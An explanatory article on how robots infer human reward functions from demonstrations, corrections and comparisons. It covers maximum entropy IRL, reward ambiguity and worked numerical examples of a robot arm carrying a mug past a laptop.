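# How household robots infer what people want from demonstrations and physical corrections

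## How a robot infers a reward from what a person does

Reward learning is a group of methods that let a robot estimate what a person wants from how they behave. The person might perform the task while the robot records it, push the robot's arm when it moves badly, pick the better of two motions, or hit the stop button. In each case the robot looks for a reward function, a rule that scores what happens during a task, under which the person's behaviour makes sense. It then plans its motion to make the total score as high as it can. The oldest branch of the field, inverse reinforcement learning, infers the reward function from demonstrations. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward function and searches for good behaviour.

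### The mug and the laptop

A robot arm carries a mug of coffee across a table. A laptop lies between the two sides, and a person sits next to the table. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021), a study of people pushing such an arm, defines the arm's state at any instant as the positions and velocities of its joints. An action is what the robot commands at that instant, here a torque at each joint. Actions move the arm from one state to the next, and the sequence of positions it passes through is its trajectory.

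Joint angles say little about what the person cares about. So the designer supplies features, measurable aspects of the behaviour that may matter. For a seven-jointed arm carrying a coffee cup, *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) lists eight of them: the tilt of the cup, the height of the robot's hand above the table, and the hand's distance from the laptop, the person, an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker. Most people would mind a great deal about the tilt and hardly at all about the marker. A weight expresses that difference. It is a number that says how much a feature counts, and its sign says in which direction. The reward of a whole trajectory ξ is then a weighted sum:

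R(ξ) = θ · Φ(ξ) = θ₁Φ₁(ξ) + θ₂Φ₂(ξ) + … + θₙΦₙ(ξ)

Here θ is the list of weights, and Φ(ξ) is the list of features, each added up along the trajectory. A positive weight on distance from the laptop favours routes that stay clear of it. The robot starts with Φ and has to learn θ.

The linear form can express any reward if every pair of state and action has its own feature, as Abbeel and Ng (2004) point out in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A hand-made list of eight features can express far fewer rewards. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) objects to hand-made features on practical grounds, because users should not have to engineer new ones for every task and room.

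### Why not just copy the motion?

A robot could instead imitate the person without inferring a reward. The usual method, behaviour cloning, collects pairs of states and expert actions and fits a function that predicts the action from the state. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), a current textbook, describes the method as simple and widely used, and explains its main weakness. Small prediction errors take the robot into states that the expert never visited, where its predictions are worse, so the errors grow. One remedy is to let the robot run, ask the expert what to do in the states the robot reached, and train again on the enlarged data.

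Even with that remedy, the robot has no record of why the person moved as they did. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a robot that watches an expert drive and must then cross a city quickly. A cloned policy may reproduce the expert's right turn at one junction but have no guidance at a junction the expert never used. If the robot instead learns a preference for fast roads with few stop signs, it can plan a route through streets it has never seen. Losey and colleagues give a household example in which a person corrects a robot arm so that it passes closer to one table. A robot that learns a reward from this correction will also pass closer to the next table.

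Abbeel and Ng compared reward learning with direct imitation on a simulated grid of 128 by 128 cells, where a few regions carried reward. Their reward-learning method came near the expert's performance after a few demonstrations, far fewer than direct imitation needed. The comparison somewhat favored reward learning, because the imitator acted at random in any state it had not seen and the features matched the rewarded regions exactly.

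The case for inferring rewards also assumes that the expert has a reward function that would produce the desired behaviour if the robot planned with it in the new environment. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) states this assumption explicitly. The survey *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) says only that modelling the objective can "potentially" improve generalisation.

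### From a demonstration to a probability

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set the problem as one of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. If the person's demonstration ξ_D really is the best trajectory, then the weights must satisfy

θ · Φ(ξ_D) ≥ θ · Φ(ξ) for every alternative trajectory ξ.

Most algorithms search for such weights in a loop:

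1. The robot records the demonstration and adds up its features.
2. It takes a trial set of weights and works out how it would behave if those weights were right.
3. It compares the features of that behaviour with those of the demonstration, and shifts the weights in the demonstration's favour.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until the weights settle, and then plans with them.

The inequality alone has two problems. First, setting every weight to zero satisfies it, and so do many reward functions that are more reasonable. Second, people don't act optimally. If a person's hand wobbles while guiding the arm, the resulting trajectory won't rank first under any sensible reward function.

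The common way to deal with both is to replace the inequality with a probability. The noisily rational model, also called Boltzmann-rational, says that a person who has the weights θ in mind produces the trajectory ξ with probability

P(ξ | θ) = exp(β R(ξ)) / Σ exp(β R(ξ′)),

where the sum in the denominator runs over all the trajectories ξ′ that the person could have chosen. The sum makes the probabilities add up to one. It also means that a demonstration counts as evidence only relative to its alternatives. The rationality parameter β says how reliably the person picks high-reward trajectories. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the probability piles up on the best trajectory, which brings back the inequality. With a linear reward only the product of β and θ enters the formula, so doubling one and halving the other changes nothing. Researchers therefore often fix the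 overall size of θ.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the exponential form from Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for options that are good enough. If we know only that a person's choices fall short of the best available reward by a certain amount on average, the exponential distribution has the highest entropy of all the distributions with that average shortfall, meaning that it adds the least information beyond what we know. Each average shortfall corresponds to exactly one β. This argument justifies the exponential reasonably well when errors are scattered, but not when a person makes the same error every time, such as always tipping the mug the same way because the arm is heavy.

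To illustrate the model with made-up numbers, suppose there are only three routes across the table. The direct route goes over the laptop, the middle route curves round it, and the wide route follows the table's edge. Two features matter, a route's total clearance from the laptop and its length. The robot considers two sets of weights for these features. The protective weights (1, −1) favour clearance and penalise length, while the shortcut weights (0, −1) only penalise length.

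| Route | Clearance | Length | Reward under protective weights | Reward under shortcut weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Middle | 2 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Wide | 3 | 4 | −1 | −4 |

The person guides the arm along the middle route. With β = 1, a person with protective weights would choose this route with probability 1 / (0.37 + 1 + 0.37), or about 0.58. A person with shortcut weights would choose it with probability 0.14 / (0.37 + 0.14 + 0.02), or about 0.26.

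Bayes' rule turns these likelihoods into a belief about the weights:

P(θ | ξ_D) ∝ P(ξ_D | θ) P(θ)

P(θ) is the prior, the probability the robot assigned to each set of weights before the demonstration. If it started at even odds, it now gives the protective weights a probability of 0.58 / (0.58 + 0.26), or about 69%. A second demonstration of the same route raises that to 83%. If the robot had assumed a more reliable person, with β = 3, a single demonstration would have raised the probability to 95%. With β = 0, it would have stayed at 50%.

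The robot has to move while it is still unsure of the reward. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) proved that it can minimise its expected regret (the true reward lost by acting on the learned reward instead of the true one) by planning for the average of the reward functions it considers possible, weighted by their probabilities. In the example, the average weights after one demonstration are (0.69, −1), and the middle route scores best. If somebody then moves the laptop to the far end of the table, all three routes have a clearance of 3, and the direct route scores best under the same weights. A robot that had copied the demonstrated motion would still curve around the laptop's old position.

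A real arm can follow infinitely many trajectories, so nobody can write out every term of the sum in the denominator. Jeon and colleagues list the usual workarounds, such as approximating the sum near the demonstration or estimating it from sampled trajectories.

### Three classic methods

The methods that shaped the field differ in how they choose among the reward functions that fit.

Abbeel and Ng's maximum margin method came first. It looks for weights under which the expert beats every alternative policy (a rule that assigns actions to states) found so far by the widest margin. The algorithm computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the list of alternatives and searches again. It stops when no weights of limited size give the expert more than a tiny advantage. By then, some mixture of the policies on the list has nearly the same average feature totals as the expert. Since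 the reward is a weighted sum of those totals, the mixture earns nearly the same reward as the expert under any such weights, including the true ones. The robot can therefore match the expert's performance without learning what the expert wanted. This result holds only for the environment of the demonstrations, because that is where the feature totals match.

Abbeel and Ng tested the method in a driving simulator. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm learned all five, including hitting as many cars as possible. They judged the resemblance by eye because they had no true reward to measure against. A later variant, maximum margin planning, allows some violations of the margin, so it works better with an imperfect expert.

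Ramachandran and Amir keep the whole distribution over reward functions instead of choosing one. Their prior can include background knowledge, such as that most states have a reward near zero, and their algorithm samples from the posterior because calculating it exactly is too hard. They apply the exponential to single actions, so an action is more likely when an expert could still collect more total reward after taking it.

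Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to entire trajectories. They asked for the distribution over trajectories that reproduces the demonstrator's average feature totals and is otherwise as uncommitted as possible. The answer is the noisily rational formula above, with β absorbed into the weights. Their algorithm then finds the one set of weights that makes the demonstrations most probable. (Gammelli and colleagues introduce the method as a search for a distribution over reward functions, but the distribution in their equations is over trajectories.)

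Applying the exponential to actions instead of trajectories can change the probabilities a model assigns. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate this with three equally good roads between two towns, two of which share their first stretch. Their model applies the exponential to trajectories and gives each road a probability of one third. A model that applies it to actions splits the probability evenly at the first fork, so the separate road gets a half and the other two get a quarter each. An observer using the action-based model would infer a preference that comes only from the layout of the map.

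They also compared the methods on GPS records from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles. Each method predicted the driver's route on 7,403 trips that were not used in training. The maximum entropy model's most likely route matched at least 90% of the real route, by distance, on 53% of trips. The figure was 50% for the action-by-action model, 47% for maximum margin planning, and 43% for simply predicting the fastest route. The lead is modest, and taxi drivers choosing among known roads are easier to model than a person steering a seven-jointed arm by hand.

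Maximum entropy still prevailed. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) call its descendant, maximum causal entropy, the most popular formulation of inverse reinforcement learning. Gammelli and colleagues teach maximum entropy in 2026 alongside the two margin-based methods.

### Pushes, comparisons and stops as choices

The noisily rational formula requires only a chosen option, a set of alternatives and a reward for each, so the choice doesn't have to be a demonstration. Jeon and colleagues built their framework, reward-rational choice, on this observation. To interpret any human behaviour, the robot's designer specifies the options the person had, which the person may not have thought of as options, and a "grounding" that maps each option to a robot trajectory. The same likelihood and Bayesian update then apply.

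| What the person does | Options the person had | Trajectory each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrates the task | Every trajectory the person could have shown | That trajectory |
| Compares two motions | The two motions | Each motion as shown |
| Pushes the arm | Every push possible at that moment | The robot's planned trajectory, bent smoothly through the point where the push put the arm |
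| Hits the emergency stop | Stop the robot, or do nothing | The motion so far followed by standing still, or the planned motion carried to its end |

The framework also lets a robot learn from an emergency stop. Pressing a button has no reward of its own that a robot could calculate, but the person could have left the button alone. The robot can therefore treat the press as evidence that the person thought standing still was better than what it was about to do. Similarly, a push (a physical correction) applies a force to the robot's joints and also gives it evidence about the reward weights. The same approach works for spoken instructions and even the state of a room. Jeon and colleagues point out that if shoes are lined up by the front door, someone must have put them that way, which suggests that someone wants them there.

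To infer the reward correctly, the robot needs to know which options the person was choosing between. In the three-route example, with β = 1 and even odds on the two sets of weights, the probability of the protective weights rises to 73% if the person prefers the middle route to the direct one. It falls to 45% if the person prefers the middle route to the wide one, because someone who only wants a short route is even more likely to have that preference. In a comparison, the robot knows the alternative, but with a demonstration or a push it has to assume what the alternatives were. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong assumption can make the inferred reward worse.

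*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adopts the framework but treats a correction as a choice between only two trajectories, the corrected one and the robot's original. For demonstrations, it returns to scoring one action at a time, much as Ramachandran and Amir did.

Larian and colleagues also measured how far each kind of feedback narrows down the weights in a small simulated world. With five pieces of feedback, demonstrations ruled out the most weights, because each one is preferred to many alternatives at once, and emergency stops ruled out the fewest. With unlimited feedback, comparisons ruled out the most, because they can pair any two trajectories.

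A robot can also combine different kinds of evidence by multiplying their likelihoods, if each observation depends only on the person's weights and not on the other observations. Jeon and colleagues worked through a case with a robot arm that had to balance efficient motion against its distances from a person and from a table. They started with 1,371 candidate settings of the three weights. First, a designer wrote weights that produced the right motion in two training environments. Many other candidates also fitted that motion, but some of them brought the arm too close to the person in two new environments. Next, the person improved one of the robot's trajectories, which eliminated candidates that gave up too much efficiency to stay near the table. One comparison between two trajectories then left a small group of candidates, all of which produced the correct motion in all four environments.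 The calculation treated every answer as exact, which is the limit of very large β, so a single careless answer could have permanently eliminated the right weights.

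## One demonstration of carrying a mug past a laptop

People who want different things may still guide a robot arm along the same path. Reward ambiguity means that several reward functions explain the same data, and one demonstration nearly always leaves some ambiguity. The example below has only three paths and three candidate reward functions, so it can be calculated by hand. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar scene, but the numbers here are made up.

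### Three paths and three explanations

The arm carries a mug from the left end of a table to the right end. A laptop lies in the middle, and a person sits at the near side. Path A goes straight over the laptop. Path B curves round it on the person's side, and path C on the far side. The closeness features are high when the mug passes near something, so a robot that should avoid the laptop needs a negative weight on laptop closeness.

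| Path | Laptop closeness | Person closeness | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (straight) | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| B (person's side) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| C (far side) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.5 |

The person guides the arm along B. The robot considers three explanations, each a set of weights for the three features, listed in the order of the table. All three penalise length a little.

| Explanation | Weights | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C | Probability of B |
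|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the laptop | (−4, 0, −1) | −5.0 | −2.1 | −2.3 | 0.53 |
| Stay near the person | (0, 4, −1) | −0.2 | 1.9 | −1.1 | 0.85 |
| Both | (−2, 2, −1) | −2.6 | −0.1 | −1.7 | 0.78 |

The last column uses the noisily rational model with β = 1. Under "avoid the laptop", for example, path B earns −4 × 0.2 − 1.3 = −2.1, and its probability is

e^−2.1 / (e^−5.0 + e^−2.1 + e^−2.3) = 0.122 / (0.007 + 0.122 + 0.100) = 0.53.

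If the robot started with equal priors, it divides each probability by their sum, 2.17, and gets 0.25 for "avoid the laptop", 0.39 for "stay near the person" and 0.36 for "both". The laptop explanation becomes less likely because someone who only wants to protect the laptop would be almost as happy with C, and would choose it 44% of the time.

B is the best path under all three explanations, so a person who never made mistakes would always show B, and the robot would learn nothing about which explanation was right. At β = 10, which describes a very reliable person, the three probabilities are 0.31, 0.35 and 0.35, almost unchanged from where they started. Everything the robot learned at β = 1 came from its assumption about how often people pick a path that isn't their favourite. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and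 colleagues, 2022) describes the same effect for comparisons between two trajectories. Perfect choices reveal only which reward is higher, but noisy ones also reveal how far apart the two rewards are. The paper adds that this extra information depends heavily on the exact form of the noise, and nobody knows that form for a real person.

### Showing the same path five times

Suppose the person shows B five times without rearranging anything. The robot raises each probability to the fifth power, which gives 0.043, 0.452 and 0.287, and divides each result by their sum. "Avoid the laptop" drops to 0.06, "stay near the person" rises to 0.58, and "both" barely changes, at 0.37.

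The drop is suspicious, because a person who only cares about the laptop has good reason to show their best path, B, all five times. The formula treats each showing as an independent choice among the three paths. Under that assumption, someone protecting the laptop would choose C nearly half the time and would show B five times in a row only 4% of the time. But people tend to repeat a path that works. If the person repeated their first choice, the four extra showings add almost no evidence, and the robot's estimate should still be about 0.25.

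### Moving the person to the other side

Now the person moves to the far side of the table. Path A's features stay the same. Path B's become (0.2, 0.1, 1.3) because it no longer passes the person, and path C's become (0.2, 0.8, 1.5) because it now does. Before the move, the best path was the same under every explanation, but now it depends on which explanation is correct.

| Explanation | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
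|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the laptop | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Stay near the person | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.82 |
| Both | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.71 |

The person shows B again. For each explanation, the robot multiplies the probability of B in the old scene by its probability in the new one, then divides each product by their sum, as before.

| Explanation | Before any demonstration | After one B | After five Bs in the first scene | After one B in each scene |
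|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the laptop | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.57 |
| Stay near the person | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Both | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

After two demonstrations in two scenes, "avoid the laptop" is the most probable explanation, whereas five demonstrations in one scene had nearly ruled it out. "Both" still has a probability of a third, because a person with those weights would choose B about one time in five. If the person had shown C in the second scene, the probabilities would have been 0.16, 0.47 and 0.37. The robot would then have been fairly sure that the person matters, but unsure whether the laptop does too.

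How much the remaining ambiguity matters depends on the next scene. After seeing the person choose B five times in the first scene, the robot has average weights of about (−0.95, 3.05, −1). If it plans with these averages, as Ramachandran and Amir proved it should, it takes C in the second scene. If the person only wants to protect the laptop, B would have been better, but the regret is only 0.2 because C is just slightly longer.

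Then the person returns to the near side and pulls the laptop over to work on it. Path A now has the features (0.2, 0.2, 1.0), B has (0.8, 0.8, 1.3) and C has (0.1, 0.1, 1.5). The same average weights favour B, so the robot carries the coffee over the keyboard. B's true reward is −4.5, compared with −1.8 for A, so the regret is 2.7. A robot that had seen one demonstration of B in each of the first two scenes would have average weights of about (−2.92, 1.08, −1) and would take A, with zero regret.

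### Which ambiguities do harm

Skalse and colleagues propose a general test for ambiguity. If two reward functions would have produced the same data, the ambiguity between them doesn't matter as long as the robot would behave equally well whichever one it learned. They proved that in a fixed environment, unlimited demonstrations from any of the usual model experts pass this test. The first mug scene fits their result, since B is best under all three explanations. In a different scene, the best choice can depend on which explanation is right, but only for some kinds of ambiguity.

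| Change to the reward function | Effect in the same scene | Effect in a new scene |
|---|---|---|
| Set it to zero everywhere | Every path ties for best | Every path ties for best |
| Multiply it by a positive number | None | None |
| Add bonuses and charges that cancel out (potential shaping) | None | None, if they depend on where the arm really goes |
| Shift reward between the chance outcomes of an action | None | Can produce almost any behaviour |
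| Trade off features that vary together | None | Can produce bad behaviour |

A robot whose reward is zero everywhere has no reason to prefer any path, so it might carry the mug over the laptop even in the scene where it watched the demonstration. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell write that many reward functions can fit the same behaviour. They call this "degeneracy" and treat it as a key issue for all their algorithms. The all-zero reward is the extreme case because it satisfies their inequality for any demonstration. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) accept this and call the problem superficial, since in practice the demonstrator does want something.

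The noisily rational model makes the all-zero reward unlikely without that argument. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a constant reward can explain any optimal behaviour, but not in the maximum entropy framework. In the mug case, zero weights give each path a probability of one third. If the robot adds them as a fourth explanation with an equal prior, one demonstration of B lowers their probability from 0.25 to 0.13, and five lower it to 0.005.

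Doubling every weight rescales the reward but leaves the order of the paths unchanged in every scene. Amin and Singh compare this rescaling to counting money in cents instead of dollars. It causes trouble only when a designer adds a separate term, such as a penalty for energy use, because that term then counts half as much relative to the learned reward.

Amin and Singh also treat adding a constant to every state's reward as harmless, which is right for the endless tasks they study. But carrying a mug ends on arrival, so the robot collects the constant more often on a longer path. Adding 2 per unit of length would change the length weight from −1 to +1, and C would then beat B under "avoid the laptop", by 0.7 to 0.5.

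**Potential shaping.** A designer picks a number Φ(s) for every state s, called its potential, and adds the change in potential to the reward of each step. If an action a takes the arm from state s to state s′, the new reward is

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount rate, a number that makes later rewards count less. With γ = 1, all the potentials in the middle of a trajectory cancel, and the total changes by the potential of the last state minus that of the first. The three mug paths share a start and an end, so they all gain the same amount. Their order stays the same, and so do their probabilities under the noisily rational model.

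For example, let the potential be high near the person. The robot then gains reward for every centimetre it moves toward the person and loses the same amount for every centimetre it moves away. This has no effect on which path is best, even though it seems to favour being near people. A positive weight on person closeness can change the best path, because it rewards the robot for being near the person and takes nothing back when the robot leaves. If the designer kept the reward for approaching but dropped the penalty for leaving, the robot could collect the reward repeatedly by moving back and forth.

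Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed that potential shaping and positive rescaling preserve optimal behaviour in any environment. Any other change to the reward may alter it, unless the designer knows more about the environment. They wanted to speed up robots' learning with extra rewards, but their result also limits what an observer can infer. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that even a perfect record of a noisily rational expert determines the reward only up to a potential that depends on the state. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar result for continuous states and actions, and adds that the reward can also vary wherever the expert never goes.

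The guarantee for new scenes has two conditions. First, the potential must be the same wherever the task can end; Skalse and colleagues set it to zero there. Otherwise, a robot that can choose where to put the mug down would prefer the spot with the highest potential. Second, the bonuses must depend on the state the arm actually reaches. Some methods instead store a reward for each pair of state and action that includes the expected change in potential. If the same motor command leads to a different state in a new room, the robot still collects the old bonus, and the bonuses no longer cancel.

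When outcomes depend on chance, different rewards can explain the same behaviour. Suppose that moving the mug quickly spills coffee one time in ten, and that a robot infers from the person's behaviour that moving quickly has an average reward of −1. A reward of −10 for a spill and 0 otherwise has that average, but so does a reward of +8 for a spill and −2 otherwise. The two produce identical behaviour as long as the spill rate stays at one in ten. If someone fills the mug to the brim and half of all quick moves spill, the averages become −5 and +3, and a robot with the second reward would move quickly in order to spill the coffee.

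Skalse and colleagues proved that if an action's outcome probabilities differ between the old environment and the new one, then for any average value we choose, some reward function fits the old behaviour perfectly and gives the action that value in the new environment. The theorem covers rewards that depend on the outcome of an action. A designer can avoid it by letting the reward depend only on the state and the action, but only by assuming that the outcome doesn't matter to the person. It's safer to ask the person to compare a trip with a spill and a trip without one, since that one comparison separates the two reward functions.

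**Features that vary together.** The mug case has this ambiguity in its first scene. A long record of how often the person picks A, B and C would pin down two differences in reward, between A and B and between B and C. Two differences can't fix three weights. The combination

0.33 × laptop closeness + 0.16 × person closeness + 0.56 × length

comes to 0.922 on all three paths, so the robot can add any multiple of (0.33, 0.16, 0.56) to its weights without changing a single probability. Adding five times that amount to "avoid the laptop" gives the weights (−2.35, 0.8, 1.8). These weights favour long paths, much like the taste for curved trajectories that Hwang and colleagues list among the possible readings of their demonstration. No number of demonstrations in the first scene can tell them from "avoid the laptop". In the second scene, though, they favour C, while "avoid the laptop" favours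 B.

When the person is on the other side, that combination is no longer the same on every path. Given enough demonstrations and a known β, the two scenes together determine all three weights. Larian and colleagues prove a general theorem about what a single environment leaves undetermined.

### Would a preference for simple rewards settle it?

Most of the classic algorithms have the robot choose something like the simplest reward function that fits the demonstration, or the one that commits it to the least. There are several reasonable ways to define this preference precisely, and in the mug case they lead to different reward functions.

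| Rule | Choice after seeing B |
|---|---|
| Fewest weights other than zero | Tie between "avoid the laptop" and "stay near the person" |
| Smallest sum of the weights' sizes | Three-way tie, at 5 |
| Smallest sum of squared weights | "Both", with 9 against 17 and 17 |
| Largest gap between B and the next-best path | "Stay near the person", with 2.1 against 1.6 and 0.2 |
| Largest gap between B and a path known to be bad, if that path is A | "Avoid the laptop", with 2.9 against 2.5 and 2.1 |

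Ng and Russell's rule combines two of these preferences. It favors a large gap to the next-best action and subtracts a penalty for the size of the rewards. The last rule comes from *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026), which finds that many reward functions can remain even after extra constraints. The rule picks the one that best separates the demonstrators from a baseline known, or assumed, to be much worse. In the mug case, the chosen reward then depends entirely on the baseline. If the designer names C as the bad path instead of A, the rule switches to "stay near the person".

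Amin and Singh tested Ng and Russell's rule, which prefers reward functions with few rewards, on simulated mazes that should suit it. Each maze was a grid of 10 by 10 cells, in which one cell had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the other 94 had none. The algorithm saw the agent's complete optimal behaviour in one maze and used the rule to choose a reward function. Amin and Singh tried 100 random mazes with ten strengths for the rule's penalty and kept the best result. Even then, the estimated reward of at least one cell was typically wrong by more than 5, over half the largest reward in the maze.

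They also give an example of how the simplest explanation can mislead. In one maze, an agent always takes the shortest path to a cell x, so the simplest explanation is that only x has a reward. But the agent might also value another cell, y, somewhat less. In a second maze, where x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, it goes to y, so the explanation that fitted all its behaviour in the first maze was false.

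Maximum entropy is the best-known way of being non-committal, but only about trajectories, not rewards. If the only demonstration is B, the one distribution that matches its features puts all its probability on B. No finite weights produce that distribution, but scaling up the weights of any of the three explanations gets closer and closer to it, so the principle can't choose among them. The weights the robot learns therefore depend on where its algorithm starts and when it stops. If the weights start at zero, the first step moves them in the direction (−0.27, 0.43, 0.03), which is a version of "both" that leans toward the person. In the second scene, a robot with those weights would take C.

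Priors help when they are based on accurate knowledge. Suppose the designer knows that people often protect laptops and seldom want a mug carried close to themselves, and sets the priors to 0.6 for "avoid the laptop", 0.1 for "stay near the person" and 0.3 for "both". After one demonstration of B, the probabilities become 0.50, 0.13 and 0.37. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues for building in this kind of structure, such as the assumption that a reward that varies over time changes only a few times. Skalse and colleagues instead work out what the data leave undetermined before adding any assumptions, so that a designer can see whether that ambiguity matters for the job.

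### The cup and the coaster

Franzese, Celemin and Kober (2020), in *Learning Interactively to Resolve Ambiguity in Reference Frame Selection*, studied the same problem on a real robot arm. A person guides the gripper to a cup that stands on a coaster. If the cup and the coaster are later in separate places, the robot can't tell from the recorded motion which one to go to, because the gripper approached both at once during the demonstration.

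Their system, LIRA, doesn't learn reward weights. It divides a demonstration into segments and records where the gripper ended each one, relative to every object in view. In a new scene, it works out where each object would now put that endpoint and groups the endpoints that coincide. The arm moves toward the largest group and gives the person a chance to object. Franzese and colleagues built three ways to do so:

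- The person can answer "right" or "wrong". A "wrong" rules out only the group the arm was heading for.
- The person can push the arm toward the correct endpoint, which also rules out every endpoint in the opposite direction.
- The person can move the gripper close to the correct endpoint by hand. The system keeps the nearest group and drops all the others.

The next segment of the demonstration also helps the system choose between the cup and the coaster. The gripper closes, and from then on its distance to the cup stays constant, so the person must have been picking up the cup. The system therefore tries the cup first. This prior is based on how grasping works, and it is more useful here than a general preference for simplicity, because "go to the cup" and "go to the coaster" are equally simple. If the person had wanted the coaster, a push toward it would have corrected the choice.

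The clue doesn't indicate where to put an object down, so the arm relied on a person's correction for that. In one test, a person showed the arm how to put a cucumber in the cucumber crate, and somebody then swapped the cucumber and apple crates. The arm found the cucumber by itself but carried it toward the apples. It stopped before letting go, and a light push toward the other crate was enough to correct it. In another test, the demonstration ended with a black box on top of an orange one, which stood on a green one. When the person later separated the orange and green boxes, the arm had two possible places for the black box. The person pushed the arm toward the green box, which the black box had never touched in the demonstration.

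The stack also shows why repeating the demonstration helps so little. As long as the orange box stays on the green one, the black box ends up in the same place whether the robot positions it relative to the orange box or the green one. A person who approves the motion therefore approves both readings. The system keeps both and has to choose between them only when the orange and green boxes are separated.

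Twelve engineering students with no experience of guiding a robot by hand then taught the arm to stack six numbered boxes in pairs. Each used LIRA and a simpler system that chose at random among the possible readings and needed a complete new demonstration whenever it chose wrongly. The simpler system needed four demonstrations of about two minutes each. LIRA needed one, followed by pushes that lasted about a second, and it cut the teaching time by at least half. It never completed the task wrongly, and the students rated it less demanding on all six questions of a standard workload questionnaire. However, random choice is a weak baseline, and a robot that asked for a second demonstration in a well-chosen scene might have removed much of LIRA's advantage.

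The method also depends on an attentive person and a complete list of readings. If nobody pushes the arm within a set time, LIRA treats this as approval and deletes the other readings, so a person who looks away can confirm a mistake. Franzese and colleagues wanted the arm to put a cucumber in the middle of a box, but when they switched to a bigger box, neither edge gave the right endpoint. They had to add endpoints defined by pairs of objects. The arm then tried the right edge and the left edge, was told both were wrong, and went to the middle.

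## A demonstrator whose mistakes are unknown

Suppose the person in the mug scene guides the arm along path A, straight over the laptop, instead of path B as before. They may not mind a mug above the keyboard, or they may have tried to go round the laptop but found the arm too heavy to steer. The noisily rational model suits scattered mistakes, but not consistent ones like those made with an arm that keeps sliding the same way.

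Beginners often give flawed demonstrations. In *How Much Progress Did I Make?* (2024), Yu, Fang and colleagues had 40 non-experts steer a robot that added toppings to ice cream. Some flaws came from steering errors and others from people trying things out. Part of a push may also be accidental. And a path that looks careless may come from a person who cares about something the robot doesn't represent.

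### Two people with the same record

Suppose two people are both noisily rational with β = 1. One is careless and only wants a short path, while the other is careful and has the "avoid the laptop" weights from the last section. The arm goes where the careless person steers it, but it slides onto path A on 41% of the careful person's attempts, whatever they intended.

| Person | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
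|---|---|---|---|
| Careless, arm obeys | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Careful, arm obeys | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Careful, arm slides onto A | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.26 |

The careless person and the careful person with the sliding arm produce each path at the same rate, even before rounding. B and C are equally close to the laptop, so both people choose between them by length alone, and the right rate of sliding removes the remaining difference. A robot couldn't tell the two apart even after a thousand demonstrations in this scene. If it starts with even odds and assumes the arm doesn't slide, a single demonstration of A makes it 94% sure that the person is careless.

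If somebody takes the laptop off the table and the arm still slides at the same rate, the careful person follows A 66% of the time and the careless person 43%, so we can tell them apart. But this works only if the rate doesn't depend on the laptop. If the arm slides 41% of the time when the laptop is there and never when it's gone, the two records match again.

### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turn this problem into a general argument:

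1. What a person does depends on a reward function R and on a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour. The planner includes all of the person's skill, bias and clumsiness. If π is the person's policy, then p(R) = π.
2. The robot observes only π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that it knows π perfectly, for every situation, so further demonstrations can't help.
3. For any reward function at all, some planner produces π. The proof takes one line: choose the planner that outputs π whatever reward it receives.
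4. The robot could prefer the simplest pair of planner and reward, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can generate. But several absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair that fits.
5. The pair that a sensible observer would choose is more complex than the absurd ones, so a preference for simplicity counts against it.

Suppose the person's arm always ends up over the laptop. All the pairs below then fit their behaviour perfectly.

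| Planner | What the person wants | What a robot with this reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible: tries to do well, but the arm is hard to steer | The mug kept away from the laptop | Go round the laptop |
| Fully rational | Exactly the movements they made (1 point for each, 0 for any other) | Repeat path A |
| Fully anti-rational: always takes the worst action | Anything except those movements (−1 for each, 0 for any other) | Make any other movements |
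| Indifferent: makes these movements whatever the reward | Nothing (0 everywhere) | Take any path |
| The sensible planner reversed | The mug close to the laptop | Take path A on purpose |

The fully rational, anti-rational and indifferent pairs are short because a program can build them from any other pair that fits. The program runs that pair's planner on its reward to get π, then turns π into one of the three pairs with only a few more lines. Reversing a pair takes even less code, because the program only flips the sign of the reward and flips it back in the planner.

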